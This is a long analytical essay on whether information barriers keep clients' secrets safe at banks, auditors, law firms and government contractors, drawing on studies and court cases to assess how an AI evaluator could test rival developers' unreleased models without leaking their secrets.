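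The comparison with sister funds also has a weakness. Lee and colleagues conclude from it that dealers and funds in the same group would share a lot of information if there were no barrier. But sister funds may trade together because they have the same managers or follow the same strategy. The much larger reaction among funds that use the same dealers shows that such common causes matter. A dealer and a fund do different work for different customers, so they might share much less even without a barrier. The reaction of the dealers' clients is therefore better evidence that the test can detect a leak.

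### Did tougher enforcement make the difference?

Lee and colleagues attribute their result to the tighter rules that governments introduced after the 2008 financial crisis, and in the 2025 version of the paper they particularly emphasize enforcement since 2018. The timing is consistent with this explanation. Most of the studies that found leaks used data from before the new rules, and the German data end in 2017, when American regulators were still putting some of those rules into effect.

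But American brokers have had a legal duty to maintain barriers since 1988, and the SEC punished several for weak barriers in the 1990s and 2000s. If such penalties were enough, the older studies should have found fewer leaks. Enforcement may have become more frequent or more frightening since then, but showing that this made the difference would require evidence of how banks responded. Not every firm improved promptly, since Virtu left its customers' data open to its own traders until April 2019.

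The shekel data begin in 2019, so they can't show whether the same barriers leaked before 2018. They also can't be used to compare banks that face strict enforcement with banks that don't. Israeli regulators don't enforce these barriers, but the SEC does, and every banking group in the sample also operates in the United States. The barriers might have held because the SEC enforces them, because the banks had better software to monitor messages, or because dealers and funds had never shared much.

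The older studies also looked at different kinds of confidential information. A loan officer may know for weeks that a company will issue a profit warning. Information about a large currency trade loses its value within a few days, so it has less time to spread through a casual conversation or a risk manager's request. The German study measured whether banks traded in the right direction, while Lee and her colleagues measured how much the funds traded. Because of these differences, the contrast between the two studies is weak evidence about enforcement.

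Other evidence also makes it doubtful that the barriers simply improved over time. Griffin and his colleagues found little sign of leaks even before the new rules took effect. But Lee and colleagues cite Kondor and Pintér (2022), who found in post-crisis data that funds made higher profits when dealers in the same group did more of their business with well-connected clients. The dealers may have passed on what they had learned from those clients.

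A better test would apply one method to the same banks before and after enforcement changed. Researchers could repeat the German study with trades from after 2018. If banks no longer made well-timed trades before unscheduled news about their borrowers, the case for enforcement would be much stronger, especially if the improvement was greatest at banks that regulators had recently inspected. The shekel study is good evidence that a barrier can hold in a closely supervised industry, but only weak evidence of why the barrier held.

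### When the secret leaves through a client

The barriers inside the banking groups seemed to hold, but the dealers' clients reacted strongly to the same large trades. Hedge funds, which trade more aggressively than most investors, reacted more than twice as strongly as other client funds. Clients also reacted more if they specialised in the same currency or type of asset as the dealer. Dealers have a reason to keep such clients well informed, since the clients can take their business elsewhere. Some of what dealers tell them may be ordinary market talk, but some probably comes from other customers' orders.

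A barrier between departments can't prevent this, because the same dealer serves all of these clients. It learns about one client's plans in the normal course of its work and can mention them to another. An AI evaluator has the same problem if the same specialists test models from several developers.

Insurance companies that trade corporate bonds seem to benefit from the same kind of favour. Huber, Watts and Zhu (2024), in *Information Flows in Trading Networks*, found that investors who trade with more dealers make better decisions before a company's credit prospects change. They conclude that dealers reward their customers with private information. Treasury & Risk reported in March 2025 that the more important an insurer was to a dealer's business, the better it tended to time its trades before mergers, especially if the dealer belonged to a bank working on the takeover. The pattern remained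 after accounting for the better prices that investors with many dealers can get.

A large insurer's timing improves when its dealer's own bank is involved in the deal. This is hard to explain by the better analysts a large insurer may have, even if good analysts may choose to work with many dealers. In such a case, the secret starts with the bankers who advise on the takeover. Unless they told the insurer themselves, someone at the bank must have passed the secret to the bond dealers or given them enough hints to guess it. These results suggest that some information still gets through the barrier between bankers and dealers, which the shekel study did not test.

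## What happens when rival companies share an auditor or a bank?

In 1989 the accounting firms Ernst & Whinney and Arthur Young merged to form Ernst & Young, which then audited both Coca-Cola and PepsiCo. Coca-Cola objected, and in early 1990 Ernst & Young gave up PepsiCo. According to Sarich and Brown's company history *Ernst & Young*, the firm chose Coca-Cola because it had been a client since 1924, PepsiCo only since 1965, and because it paid $14 million a year for its audit, against PepsiCo's $8.8 million. There is no sign of a leak. Ernst & Young had about 6,100 partners and could easily have given each company its own team, but Coca-Cola evidently wanted more protection than that.

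An auditor checking a company's accounts sees costs, contracts and forecasts that a rival would like to know. A rival that learned them would probably change its own products or plans rather than buy shares, so trading records like those from the banks would seldom reveal the leak. Economists who study auditors and banks have instead asked whether companies avoid sharing an adviser with a rival, and whether companies that do share one start to act alike.

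### Do companies trust a rival's bank?

Before an investment bank sells a company's new shares or bonds, it has to learn about the company's plans. *Competition and the Structure of Vertical Relationships in Capital Markets* (Asker and Ljungqvist, 2008) studied such sales by large American companies from 1975 to 2003 and found that banks rarely served more than one of the biggest companies in an industry. In 1987, for example, Citicorp asked its bank, First Boston, to stop helping a competitor, Manufacturers Hanover, sell securities. First Boston denied that it had a conflict of interest.

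Bank mergers offer a test, because they can suddenly leave two rivals with the same bank. In 18 cases, a company's bank merged with the bank of one of the three largest companies in the same industry, and the company later sold shares again. The company chose a different bank in 17 of those cases. Companies changed banks 63% of the time after a merger that brought in no large rival, and 50% of the time when there had been no merger. The difference is large, but there were only 18 cases. The results for bonds were similar but statistically weaker.

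These companies might have avoided sharing a bank for reasons other than secrecy. A bank's specialists may be too busy to serve two companies in one industry well, and the bank might help one client take over the other. To separate these explanations, Asker and Ljungqvist looked at industries such as airlines, trucking and electricity, where the US government had once restricted competition. Two electricity companies with separate regional monopolies might both want the same banker's time, and one might buy the other. But neither would lose customers if the other learned its plans.

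Before deregulation, companies did not seem to care whether a bank also served a large company in their industry. Afterwards, serving one of the three largest cut a bank's chance of being hired to run a share sale by about a third. This is fairly good evidence that companies feared leaks, but the sample contained only 126 share sales, and the change after deregulation was of borderline statistical significance. Deregulation also tends to lead to takeovers, so some companies may have worried about the bank's loyalty rather than leaks.

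Companies also seem to want what a bank knows about their rivals. Asker and Ljungqvist compared banks that still served a rival with banks that had recently lost one as a client, for instance because another company had bought it. They assumed that a bank's appeal has these parts:

- Bank that still serves the rival: industry expertise + knowledge of the rival − risk of leaks to the rival
- Bank that has lost the rival: industry expertise + knowledge of the rival

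The difference between the two is the risk of leaks. By this measure, a company selling shares was about 55% less likely to choose a bank that could leak to its rival. But a past relationship with a rival made a bank 42% to 132% more likely to win the business, depending on the method. This may be partly because the bank's staff had more free time after losing a client.

Leaving an adviser therefore carries its own risk. If a developer stopped working with an evaluator, their contract would still bind the evaluator, but the evaluator would know the developer's weaknesses and no longer need the developer's goodwill.

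Avoiding rivals' banks is expensive because it leaves fewer banks to choose from. In the ten years around deregulation, fees for selling shares rose by about 52 cents per $100 raised, although deregulated companies may also have been riskier and harder for banks to assess. In the 2010 published version of their paper, Asker and Ljungqvist add that the desire to avoid sharing a bank substantially affected corporate investment.

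### Why rivals avoid the same audit partner

Public companies must have an auditor, and only a handful of firms can audit the largest ones, so some rivals have to share. Most of the experienced audit partners in a 2020 survey remembered a client or potential client worrying that information would leak to a competitor (Zhao, 2021, *The Impact of Trade Secrets Law on Auditor Sharing Among Peer Companies*).

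Zhao also describes how Aobdia (2015) measured this reluctance, using events that changed how much a leak could hurt a company but not the auditors' expertise. When large accounting firms merged in 1989 and 1998, companies were more likely to leave their auditor if the merger would have given them the same auditor as a rival. Cuts in American import tariffs exposed some industries to more competition, so companies in them had more to lose from a leak. The chance that two companies in an affected industry shared an auditor fell by about two percentage points, from an average of 19%.

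In 1994 Texas weakened its enforcement of non-compete agreements, which stop employees from joining a rival. Employees could then take secrets to competitors more easily, so using a separate auditor did less to protect those secrets. Many rivals already shared an auditor, and the increase after the change was modest. The chance that two Texas companies in the same industry shared one rose by about one percentage point, from an average of 22%.

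Zhao tested the same idea in reverse. Courts in some states have let companies stop a former employee from working for a rival on the grounds that she would inevitably disclose their secrets. If fewer secrets leave with employees, a leak through the auditor becomes relatively more damaging. In 226,600 observations of pairs of companies from 2000 to 2017, Zhao found no average change in auditor sharing after a state adopted this doctrine, but companies with trade secrets became less likely to use a competitor's audit office. Pairs of such companies that both used one of the largest accounting firms became more likely to share an office. Zhao attributes this to the large firms having more reputation to protect and more money to lose in a lawsuit. A small AI evaluator has much less money to lose, so it can't reassure developers much in that way.

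The Texas result suggests that a shared evaluator may add less to the risk of leaks than developers fear. Most American frontier developers are based in California, where courts generally refuse to enforce non-compete agreements, so their researchers can already take a lot of know-how to a competitor. An evaluator is still unusual in that it may see several developers' current work at once.

*Client Concerns About Information Spillovers from Sharing Audit Partners*, by Kang, Lennox and Pandey (2020), shows that rivals were less likely to share an audit partner, the senior accountant in charge of an audit, when a leak would hurt them more. This concern did not stop them from sharing an audit office. Companies seem willing to rely on a barrier between two partners in the same office, but not on one partner's ability to ignore what she has learned from a rival. They may also have less choice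 of office than of partner, since a city has only a few offices that can audit a large company.

If developers think the same way, they should care more about who leads each evaluation than about how many rivals the evaluator works for. METR has published no rule on who leads evaluations.

A company that distrusts its auditor but must have an audit can only change auditors, whereas a developer can usually choose how much an evaluator sees, so it may keep a shared evaluator it distrusts and give it less access. An outsider would find it hard to tell whether the developer limited access because it feared leaks or because deeper access takes more staff time and computing power.

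### Do clients of the same auditor learn from each other?

Companies' reluctance to share an adviser shows that they fear leaks, but that fear could be unfounded. Aobdia's dissertation, *Sharing Suppliers and Information Spillovers*, therefore also looked for signs of leaks, and found that clients of the same auditor were more alike in how much they spent on investment, research, advertising and overheads. The similarity persisted after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002 stopped auditors from selling many kinds of consulting to the companies they audit, so the information may have passed through the audits themselves.

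Similar companies may simply prefer the same auditor. Aobdia tested this explanation using the sudden collapse of Arthur Andersen, one of the five largest accounting firms, in 2002. After a scandal over Andersen's work for the energy company Enron, all its clients had to find new auditors. If these companies had been alike for reasons other than sharing an auditor, they should have stayed alike. Aobdia found that their decisions were less similar in 2003 than in 2001.

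This result is complicated by the fact that pairs of former Andersen clients that moved to the same new auditor diverged in their decisions about as much as pairs that moved to different ones. Aobdia's explanation is that information had passed through particular people and teams, which the collapse broke up even where both clients went to the same firm, and that new connections take time to form. This is plausible, but the disruption of changing auditors may also have affected the clients' decisions in ways unrelated to shared information.

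In a later paper, *Do Shared Auditors Facilitate Follow-on Innovation?*, Tian, Yan and Zuo (2026) used the same collapse to study connections as they formed. They examined how often American public companies cited each other's patents between 2000 and 2018, using a sample of 162,483 pairs of companies. A patent usually cites earlier inventions that it builds on or resembles, so citations give a rough idea of whose work a company is using.

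Companies that used the same local audit office cited each other's patents 6.6% more often than comparable pairs that didn't, after accounting for the similarity of their technologies, the distance between them, and any shared investors or directors. Using different offices of the same accounting firm made little difference. Arthur Andersen's collapse left some companies sharing an audit office without having chosen to. Their citations of each other rose by 6.0% compared with pairs that still used different offices. The two groups had followed similar trends before the collapse.

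The increase appeared only after the new auditors had spent some time with their clients. This delay fits Aobdia's explanation that connections depend on people who know the companies well. It also makes an unrelated shock in 2002 a less likely cause, since the effect of such a shock would probably have been immediate.

The companies in these pairs were not all rivals, and 6% is a small change in how often they cited each other. The effect rose to 8.6% when both companies did a lot of research. It was also stronger for recent patents and for inventions that other companies could readily use. A related study, *Knowledge sharing via common auditors*, also links shared auditors to clients' research spending, and finds more innovation in later years at companies that responded more to information from their auditors.

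A company may gain the most when its rival has already left the auditor. Kleppe (2020), in *Auditor Information Spillovers and Company Operating Performance*, studied companies that hired an auditor a competitor had recently dismissed. Their operating performance improved significantly, and they paid the auditor a premium that did not seem to reflect better audits. Companies that change auditors may make other changes at the same time, so the new auditor may not explain all of the improvement. But the premium suggests that both the company and the auditor knew the auditor's experience with the competitor was valuable. Companies similarly preferred banks that had recently lost a rival as a client.

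### When a buyer and its target share an auditor

Takeovers create an especially strong motive to misuse an auditor's knowledge, because a buyer that knows a target's weaknesses can offer a lower price. *Shared Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions* (Dhaliwal, Lamoreaux and colleagues, 2013) found that buyer and target had the same auditor in about a quarter of public acquisitions. The published version found that companies were more likely to receive a bid from a buyer with the same auditor, and that such buyers paid a smaller premium over the market price. In these deals, the buyer's shares did better than usual when the deal was announced, and the target's did worse. These results came mainly from deals in which one local office had audited both companies and the target was small.

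The auditor may have given the buyer information that helped the buyer bargain, and may also have made the target's accounts easier to trust or understand. *Common auditors and cross-country M&A transactions* found lower premiums in international deals too, and a greater rise in the combined company's return on assets afterwards. The effects were stronger when the two companies followed different accounting standards, which suggests that a shared auditor was especially helpful with unfamiliar accounts.

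But a buyer that feels surer of what it is getting would often be willing to pay more. The lower price suggests that the buyer gained more from the shared auditor than the target's shareholders did, whether or not anyone broke a rule.

After the takeover, passing on the same knowledge harms nobody, because the buyer owns the target. Ai, Myers and Schmardebeck (2022), in *Common Auditors in Mergers and Acquisitions*, concluded that auditors whose office had served both companies helped transfer knowledge about the target. Audit fees rose less after these deals.

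### How know-how gets past a barrier

The patents that Tian and colleagues studied were public, so companies could read them without a leak from an auditor. But a patent doesn't show whether an invention will make money, and Tian and colleagues think that auditors help their clients judge which inventions are worth pursuing. The stronger effect for recent patents supports this, because new inventions have the shortest commercial record and outsiders therefore have the least evidence of their value. The researchers could not observe what auditors told anyone.

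An auditor's judgment at one client may depend on confidential information from another, even if no technical secret leaks. Suppose an auditor knows from a client's accounts that its patented coating is selling far better than outsiders realise. When engineers at another client dismiss such coatings, she asks whether they have looked at the recent patents. She reveals no sales figures and mentions no client, but she might never have asked if she hadn't seen the accounts. The engineers may now spend a year on an idea they would have ignored.

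A leaked secret is a specific fact, such as last month's sales, and its owner can identify it and say who had a duty to protect it. Know-how carried from one client to another instead changes what someone notices, asks or expects. An information barrier can keep the second client's audit team from opening the first client's accounts, but it can't erase the judgment someone gained by reading them. Accountants generally don't treat the expertise they gain on a job as confidential, and their firms can pass it to other clients as advice on best practice.

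In AI evaluation, the closest equivalent to a public patent is a published research method. Developers can read hundreds of papers on how to train models, but they can't easily tell which methods still work on the largest ones. An evaluator that has seen several developers' training details may know that two of them use a certain method and that another tried it and gave up. If one of its researchers asks the next developer why it doesn't use that method, she has pointed it to a method worth investigating. She could reveal almost as much by losing interest when the developer describes a method she knows has failed elsewhere.

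A security test can also expose the previous client's weakness. If a researcher starts with an attack that got past one developer's monitoring, the next developer can infer that the attack has worked somewhere. If that developer also knows which company she visited last, it can guess where. Most people would still want her to try the attack, because testing it makes the second developer's models safer.

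File permissions and codenames would not stop any of these exchanges. Separate teams might help more, but the patent study doesn't show how much, because it measured whether two companies shared an audit office, not whether the same accountants worked for both. One partner may have carried the knowledge, and a rule could keep that partner away from the second client. Or colleagues may have passed it on by discussing their work in general terms. An AI evaluator with a few dozen researchers is closer in size to one audit office than to a whole accounting firm, so either could happen there.

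Nobody could repeat these studies on AI developers. Tian and colleagues needed more than 160,000 pairs of companies to measure an effect of about 6%. METR has worked with five developers, which make ten pairs. Researchers at those developers also read the same papers and change jobs. A transfer of know-how as large as the one between audit clients would be undetectable in so few pairs.

### What clients gain from sharing

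Companies sometimes share advisers by choice. Kang and colleagues found that when companies had no reason to worry about leaks, sharing an audit partner could lead to lower fees and fewer misstatements in the accounts. A partner who already knows the industry needs less time to learn how a new client works and is more likely to notice an odd figure.

Sharing an auditor can also help when two clients do business with each other. Ton (2023), in *Do Shared Auditors Improve Audit Quality?*, found that borrowers and lenders both got better audits when they shared an auditor. An auditor that knows a borrower is in trouble should be better at judging whether the borrower's bank has set aside enough money for losses. This is useful to the bank's investors, but the borrower might not want its information used this way. Auditors have been sued over what they owe each client in such cases.

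Some of the benefit comes from colleagues talking to each other. A 2025 study, *The opportunity for partner industry knowledge sharing within audit offices*, found that clients had to correct their published accounts less often when partners in an office had more opportunity to share knowledge of an industry. The study did not measure whether partners actually talked, and good offices may attract more specialists. Still, an evaluator that completely separated its teams would risk losing this kind of improvement.

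Investors who own several companies in an industry also seem to value a shared auditor because companies are easier to compare when the same people have applied the same methods to each. George Mason University's *The 'Big Three' asset managers use auditor-sharing for portfolio management* describes a study by Young Hoon Kim of nearly five million yearly pairings of American companies from 2001 to 2021. Companies in the same industry were 4.2% more likely to share an auditor if they had a large investor in common. After the asset manager BlackRock bought a competitor in 2009, companies that newly shared an owner became 7.9% more likely to share an auditor with others in their industry.

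Pairs of companies that shared both an investor and an auditor also had fewer corrections to their accounts. Kim thinks this is partly because an auditor that fails one company may also lose the investor's other companies as clients.

Comparability matters at least as much in AI testing, where results depend heavily on the tester's skill. In its 2026 pilot, METR could examine four developers' models by similar methods and say how they differed. If each developer had its own evaluator, a low hacking score could mean either that the model was less dangerous or that its evaluator was worse at getting it to hack.

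## When do courts accept an information barrier inside a law or accounting firm?

Most of the law on leaked secrets helps a company only after the leak. But a client whose former lawyer or accountant is about to work for an opponent can ask a court to stop the firm from taking the job before anything leaks. The judge then has to predict whether the firm's information barrier will work, usually without evidence of a leak.

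### Why KPMG's barrier failed

The leading English case, *Prince Jefri Bolkiah v. K.P.M.G (A Firm)* (Browne-Wilkinson, Hope and colleagues, 1998), concerns a brother of the Sultan of Brunei. For many years the prince chaired the Brunei Investment Agency, which managed billions of dollars for the government. KPMG audited the agency and, from 1996 to 1998, also helped the prince with a major private lawsuit. According to the judgment, 168 of the firm's people worked for him, for fees of about £4.6 million. They learned what he owned, where it was and which companies he held it through.

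That work ended in May 1998. By July the prince had fallen from favour, and the agency asked KPMG to trace large sums that had left its funds. The investigation was likely to lead to the prince. KPMG reasoned that it had no conflict of interest because he was no longer a client, and it took the job without telling him.

KPMG set up a barrier and chose staff for the new project who confirmed that they knew nothing confidential about the prince. Most of them worked in Brunei, and the rest used a restricted room in a different building from their department. They had separate file servers, and KPMG deleted its electronic records of the prince's lawsuit. Its solicitors interviewed everyone on the new project and contacted 146 people who had worked for the prince, all of whom said they had not discussed his affairs outside the team. The solicitors could not trace another 23, who had left the firm.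 In one respect this was stricter than anything METR has published, because KPMG chose people for the new project according to what they had learned while working for the prince. Still, 11 of the roughly 50 people on the new project had done some work for him.

The first judge stopped KPMG. The Independent's *Law report* (1998) explains that a majority of the Court of Appeal let the firm continue because it had taken steps to protect the information and the prince could not show that he would suffer real prejudice. In November 1998 the House of Lords, then Britain's highest court, unanimously stopped KPMG again, though the firm could remain the agency's auditor.

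Lord Millett gave the main opinion, which Bodey (2009) quotes at length in *Re Z*. A former client must show that the firm holds his confidential information, and that it may be relevant to work for someone whose interests conflict with his. Neither is usually hard to show. The firm must then prove that there is no real risk of the information reaching the people on the new job. A small risk counts if it is real, but a "merely fanciful or theoretical" one does not. A Canadian judge had earlier required "all reasonable measures" to prevent disclosure. Lord Millett changed this to all "effective" measures, so a firm that has taken every reasonable measure will still lose if a real risk of disclosure remains. The judge does not weigh that risk against the trouble a ban would cause the new client.

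Lord Hope explained that so much depends on the precautions because, after a leak, the client may find it very difficult to prove how the information got out, when, and through whom. A developer that suspects an evaluator of a leak has the same difficulty.

CMS Law-Now's *House of Lords rule on the inadequacy of Chinese Walls* (1999) describes KPMG as "very experienced" with barriers. But the barrier in this case had to divide a single department of just over 100 people, who joined projects and returned to other work as needed. Lord Millett assumed that information moves within a firm unless special measures stop it. He thought an effective barrier had to be an established part of the firm's structure, rather than one created for the occasion that depended on sworn statements from the people doing the work. An established barrier has usually separated people before they have anything to hide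 from each other. KPMG was asking close colleagues to start keeping secrets from one another, and the court had to rely mostly on their assurances that they would.

He also listed what such barriers normally include, and Flaux (2020) reproduces the list in *Glencairn v PS Inc*. The measures, all of which a well-run bank has, are physical separation (sometimes even at meals), repeated training, strict procedures and records for crossing the barrier, monitoring by compliance staff, and punishment for breaches.

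### What made later barriers pass or fail

Within months, another judge had to decide how literally to take the remark about improvised barriers. The accounting firm Robson Rhodes was helping 659 investors in the Lloyd's insurance market sue another accounting firm, Pannell Kerr Forster. In March 1999 the investors learned that the two firms planned to merge. Only four professionals at Robson Rhodes had worked on the case, for about £67,000 in fees, and one had already left. The other three offered to keep silent and stay out of relevant meetings.

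The judge in *Young and Irby v. Rhodes and Attwood* (Laddie, 1999) thought this was not enough, because people who work side by side make mistakes that nobody can foresee. He allowed the merger on condition that, until the lawsuit was over, the three did not work in the same premises as anyone involved in the lawsuit or the disputed audits, or have any professional contact with them, though they could still meet at a Christmas party. The investors could send an independent specialist to check that Robson Rhodes had wiped its computers, and the firm would pay if it had not. Laddie thought a barrier that works is acceptable even if the firm built it after the problem arose.

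Courts have sometimes accepted less separation. The solicitor Jane Peaston was defending Koch Shipping in an arbitration when she moved to the firm acting for Koch's opponent, according to Lloyd's Maritime Law Newsletter's *Koch Shipping v Richards Butler*. She promised not to discuss the case but refused to work from a different office, Litigation Letter's *Duty on changing firms* reports. The first judge ordered her new firm to stop acting for the opponent. The Court of Appeal reversed the order in 2002 because it thought it fanciful that a solicitor of her skill and integrity would let something slip. One judge warned that courts can be persuaded in the heat of a dispute to see risks that are merely theoretical, according to the summary *Koch Shipping Inc v Richards Butler (a Firm)*.

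A judge accepted another firm's barrier largely because the secrets were years old and concerned routine transactions. In 2005 a team of lawyers joined the London office of LeBoeuf, Lamb, Greene & MacRae and brought a case accusing an investment bank of fraud. LeBoeuf had advised the same bank on related deals in the 1990s, but its conflict check missed this. It then blocked access to the old files, moved the new team to a different floor from the lawyers who had advised the bank, and promised the court that it would check the barrier every April and October and report to the bank in writing. The judge decided that LeBoeuf had "just" succeeded, and the Court of Appeal upheld his decision. Mummery (2006), in *Gus Consulting GmbH v Leboeuf Lamb Greene & Macrae*, nevertheless shared the judge's doubts about whether the firm should have taken the case.

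In 2004, the law firm Freshfields failed to persuade a court that an information barrier would let it advise Philip Green on a takeover of Marks & Spencer, a retailer it had long represented and was still advising. The judge could not see how even a firm of that size could build an effective barrier when so many of its people knew the retailer's secrets. The Court of Appeal thought an appeal had no prospect of success, according to *Marks and Spencer Group Plc and Another v Freshfields Bruckhaus Deringer*. A lawyer at another firm told the Law Gazette that Freshfields had made a mistake if it had not put up its barrier as soon as it began acting for Green. A Freshfields partner later paid a £9,000 fine and £50,000 in costs, according to a report from The Times relayed in *Conflict of interest costs Freshfields lawyer £59,000* (sally, 2007).

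A barrier can also fail because of one person. *Re Z* concerned a divorce lawyer who had represented a husband for a year and become his friend. Nine years later, one of her partners represented the wife. The firm had only about 19 lawyers, including partners. She said she could not remember the husband's finances, but the judge, Mr Justice Bodey, thought that something might jog her memory. She had also learned how the husband reacted under pressure and how to handle him, which is closer to know-how than to a secret in a file. She offered not to discuss the case, open the file or attend meetings about it, but she would still work closely with the same staff. Her offer did not persuade the judge. Counsel had cited an Australian judge's warning that colleagues can communicate without words, by "attitudes, facial expression or even by avoiding people".

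Courts sometimes accept a barrier inside a small firm. Virtuoso, a specialist law firm, had defended one company against the glassmaker Glencairn and learned the confidential settlement terms. It then defended another company against a similar claim. It used two teams, based mainly in London and Leeds, and encrypted the old files so that only three lawyers could open them. Because of the barrier, a trainee refused to speak to a solicitor who only wanted to confirm the firm's address. The judge accepted that a small firm probably leaks more easily and that people on the two sides still met regularly. But he thought a leak very unlikely, and the Court of Appeal agreed in 2020.

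Virtuoso had an easier test to pass than KPMG did. Glencairn had been its opponent, never its client, so Glencairn had to prove that the barrier did not work, and the judge could consider how losing its lawyers would harm Virtuoso's new client. Flaux limited the strict test to cases with a "true fiduciary relationship", in which one party has to act loyally in the other's interests, as a solicitor does for a client. A promise of confidentiality alone is not enough. An AI evaluator usually makes that promise, but an independent one does not undertake to serve the developer's interests. An English court might therefore make the developer prove that the barrier does not work, in which case the independence that makes an evaluator credible would also weaken the developer's legal protection.

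### When an American lawyer changes sides

In the United States, a lawyer's conflict of interest normally extends to her whole firm. Suppose a lawyer defending a company joins the firm representing the plaintiff. The American Bar Association's Model Rule 1.10, which states can adopt or change, allows the new firm to keep its client without the company's consent if it screens her in time. She cannot take part in the case or receive any share of the fee from it. The firm must promptly send the company a written description of the screen, answer its questions and, if asked, certify at reasonable intervals that it has complied.

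The fee rule removes one motive for sharing a secret with colleagues, and the notice lets the person with the most to lose monitor the barrier. METR's published rules include no similar notice. California, where most American frontier developers are based, is stricter than the model rule and doesn't allow a screen if the lawyer substantially participated in the earlier case.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in Chicago show how much the timing of a screen matters. In *LaSalle National Bank v. County of Lake* (1983), a former county lawyer joined a firm that was suing the county. He arrived in February 1981, but the firm did not screen him until August, after the county had asked the court to disqualify the firm. The court disqualified the whole firm. In *Cromley v. Board of Education* (1994), a teacher's lawyer joined the firm that was defending the school board against her. The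 firm screened him from the start, kept the files in a different office, told everyone not to discuss the case with him and gave him no share of the fee. The court let the firm continue, even though changing sides in the middle of a lawsuit looks worse than leaving a county office. A late screen can't undo conversations that have already happened, and the former client can't find out what was said.

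### Why current clients usually have to consent

A screen doesn't solve the problem if the firm still works for both sides. In *Bolkiah*, Lord Millett said that a firm can't act for one current client against another unless both clients consent, however well it protects their secrets. The American Model Rule 1.7 generally requires each client's informed consent, confirmed in writing, and bars a firm from representing opponents in the same lawsuit even if they agree. A client needs to know that its lawyer will argue as hard as she can, and keeping the other client's files from her doesn't remove the firm's interest in pleasing that other client.

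But the commentary on Rule 1.7 says that a law firm can ordinarily represent competing companies in unrelated matters without asking for their consent. In *Maling v. Finnegan* (2015), a firm had sought patents on screwless eyeglasses for both an inventor and one of his competitors. The highest court in Massachusetts held that this was not automatically a conflict, but that it could become one if the two inventions were so similar that one client's patent claims interfered with the other's.

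English law reaches a similar result through implied consent. Large accounting firms are known to audit competitors, so Lord Millett treated their clients as having consented, provided that the firm keeps each client's secrets. He relied on a case about estate agents in Bermuda, who routinely sell competing houses. Mondaq's *Chinese Walls of the Mind* quotes the rule that such an agent may act for competing sellers and keep confidential what he learns from each.

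A developer that hires an evaluator known to test its rivals' models has probably consented in the same way. This argument is weaker if the evaluator hides its client list, so it should tell each developer which competitors it may work for. A carelessly written contract can also undo that consent. Brick Court Chambers' *How do the rules on conflicts of interest affect litigation experts?* (2021) describes two companies in one expert-witness group that took work on opposite sides of disputes over the same construction project. Both sides accepted that barriers would protect the secrets, but the first company had promised its client that it had no conflict of interest. The Court of Appeal held that the promise bound the whole group, and one judge advised such firms to limit their promises to the company the client is hiring, according to RPC's *Does an expert owe a fiduciary duty to its client?*.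 Similarly, if an evaluator promises OpenAI that it will have no conflicts, separate teams may not help.

### When a wall does not help a government contractor

American procurement law distinguishes more clearly between conflicts of interest that involve secrecy and those that involve judgment. A contractor may have an unfair advantage because earlier government work gave it access to rivals' data. It may have helped write the rules of a competition it then enters, or it may have to judge something in which it has a financial interest. When a contractor sees other companies' proprietary information while advising the government, federal rules have also long required it to sign agreements with those companies to protect the information.

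In *Aetna Government Health Plans* (1995), a consultancy had helped the government evaluate bids to run military health care in California and Hawaii while its sister company was part of the winning bidder's team. The Government Accountability Office (GAO), which hears complaints from losing bidders, upheld the complaint. It said that a barrier may solve a problem of access to information but is "virtually irrelevant" when the contractor's objectivity is in doubt. An evaluator who never sees the sister company's files may still know which result would benefit her employer financially.

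When a firm's own interests could bias its judgment, the remedy is to give that judgment to someone else. In 2006 the GAO considered two complaints about a contract to advise the Defense Department on use of the radio spectrum. The winner, ITT, also made equipment that used the spectrum, so its advice could help or hurt its own products and its competitors'. The GAO upheld the first complaint, from the rival bidder Alion, because the department had not properly examined this conflict. It rejected the second after the department had reviewed the work in detail and accepted a plan to give the conflicted tasks to a separate subcontractor. The separation helped because the subcontractor had no stake in ITT's sales.

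Tribunals disagree about how much evidence of access a complainant needs. In 2010 the GAO objected to a contract for an Army hospital at Fort Benning, Georgia, because a company that had helped the Army plan the project had been negotiating to buy a designer on the winning team. A federal court overruled the GAO, and an appeals court agreed in *Turner Construction v. United States* (2011), because no hard facts showed that the designer had received useful information. In *Bolkiah*, by contrast, the firm had to prove that nothing would leak.

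### Two rivals' models in the same month

Suppose the same five specialists at an evaluator with 30 researchers test unreleased models from both OpenAI and Google in March. The evaluator would have no information barrier, so it would lose under the *Bolkiah* test and could rely only on the developers' consent.

If the evaluator uses two teams, its small size helps in one way, because five people on each side are far easier to list, question and keep apart than the 168 who worked for Prince Jefri. The evaluator should choose both teams before the first confidential file arrives, and nobody should switch teams during the tests. A judge would be more impressed if it did this for every pair of rivals than if it drew up special rules in March.

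The secrets in the LeBoeuf case were routine and years old, whereas a model's test results are most valuable in the weeks before release, so a judge would probably want more than promises of silence from an evaluator. Keeping the teams in separate offices, with no professional contact until both models are public, would be close to what Robson Rhodes had to accept. The evaluator could lift most of these restrictions after the releases, but not those that protect architecture, training methods or unfixed weaknesses in safeguards.

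The evaluator's research director would be a problem, like the senior partner in *Re Z*, if she oversaw both teams. If the evaluator has someone else with enough experience, that person could supervise one of the tests.

A written notice like the one in Rule 1.10 would reassure both developers, but it could also leak information. If the evaluator told Google in March that it had just screened five people who were testing an OpenAI model, Google would learn that the model existed and was probably close to release. The evaluator could instead get each developer's consent once, in advance, to tests of any named competitor's models at any time. It could then certify twice a year that its barriers had held, without saying which tests they had covered. It could also let each developer send an independent auditor who would report only whether the evaluator had followed its rules.

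None of this would help if OpenAI were also paying for the evaluator's computing and the evaluator had to say whose model was safer. Google might believe its secrets were secure and still object to the verdict. By the GAO's reasoning, an organisation without that financial interest should make the comparison.

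## How have firms and inspectors trusted with many clients' secrets leaked them?

Investigators have worked out how several firms and inspectors leaked secrets, whereas a court considering an information barrier usually has to guess what will happen. Most of the people responsible were allowed to know what they leaked. Scale AI and Mercor, two suppliers to rival AI developers, have also alarmed their customers, but there is much less evidence that any developer's secrets reached a competitor.

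### PwC used the Australian government's plans to win clients

In December 2013 the Australian Treasury began showing planned tax rules to Peter Collins, who led international tax services at the Australian branch of the accounting and consulting firm PwC, so that he could point out loopholes. The rules were meant to stop multinational companies from avoiding tax through artificial structures. Collins attended confidential briefings on the rules while PwC advised the kind of company the rules would affect, according to the Senate Finance and Public Administration References Committee's *PwC* (2023).

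The main safeguard was the confidentiality agreements Collins signed, one at the start and two more in 2016 and 2018. The regulator of tax advisers later found that PwC had no adequate arrangements for managing the conflict of interest. Even a good barrier between departments would have done little to prevent the leak, because he worked on both sides of it, like the McKinsey partners who advised companies and oversaw investments in them.

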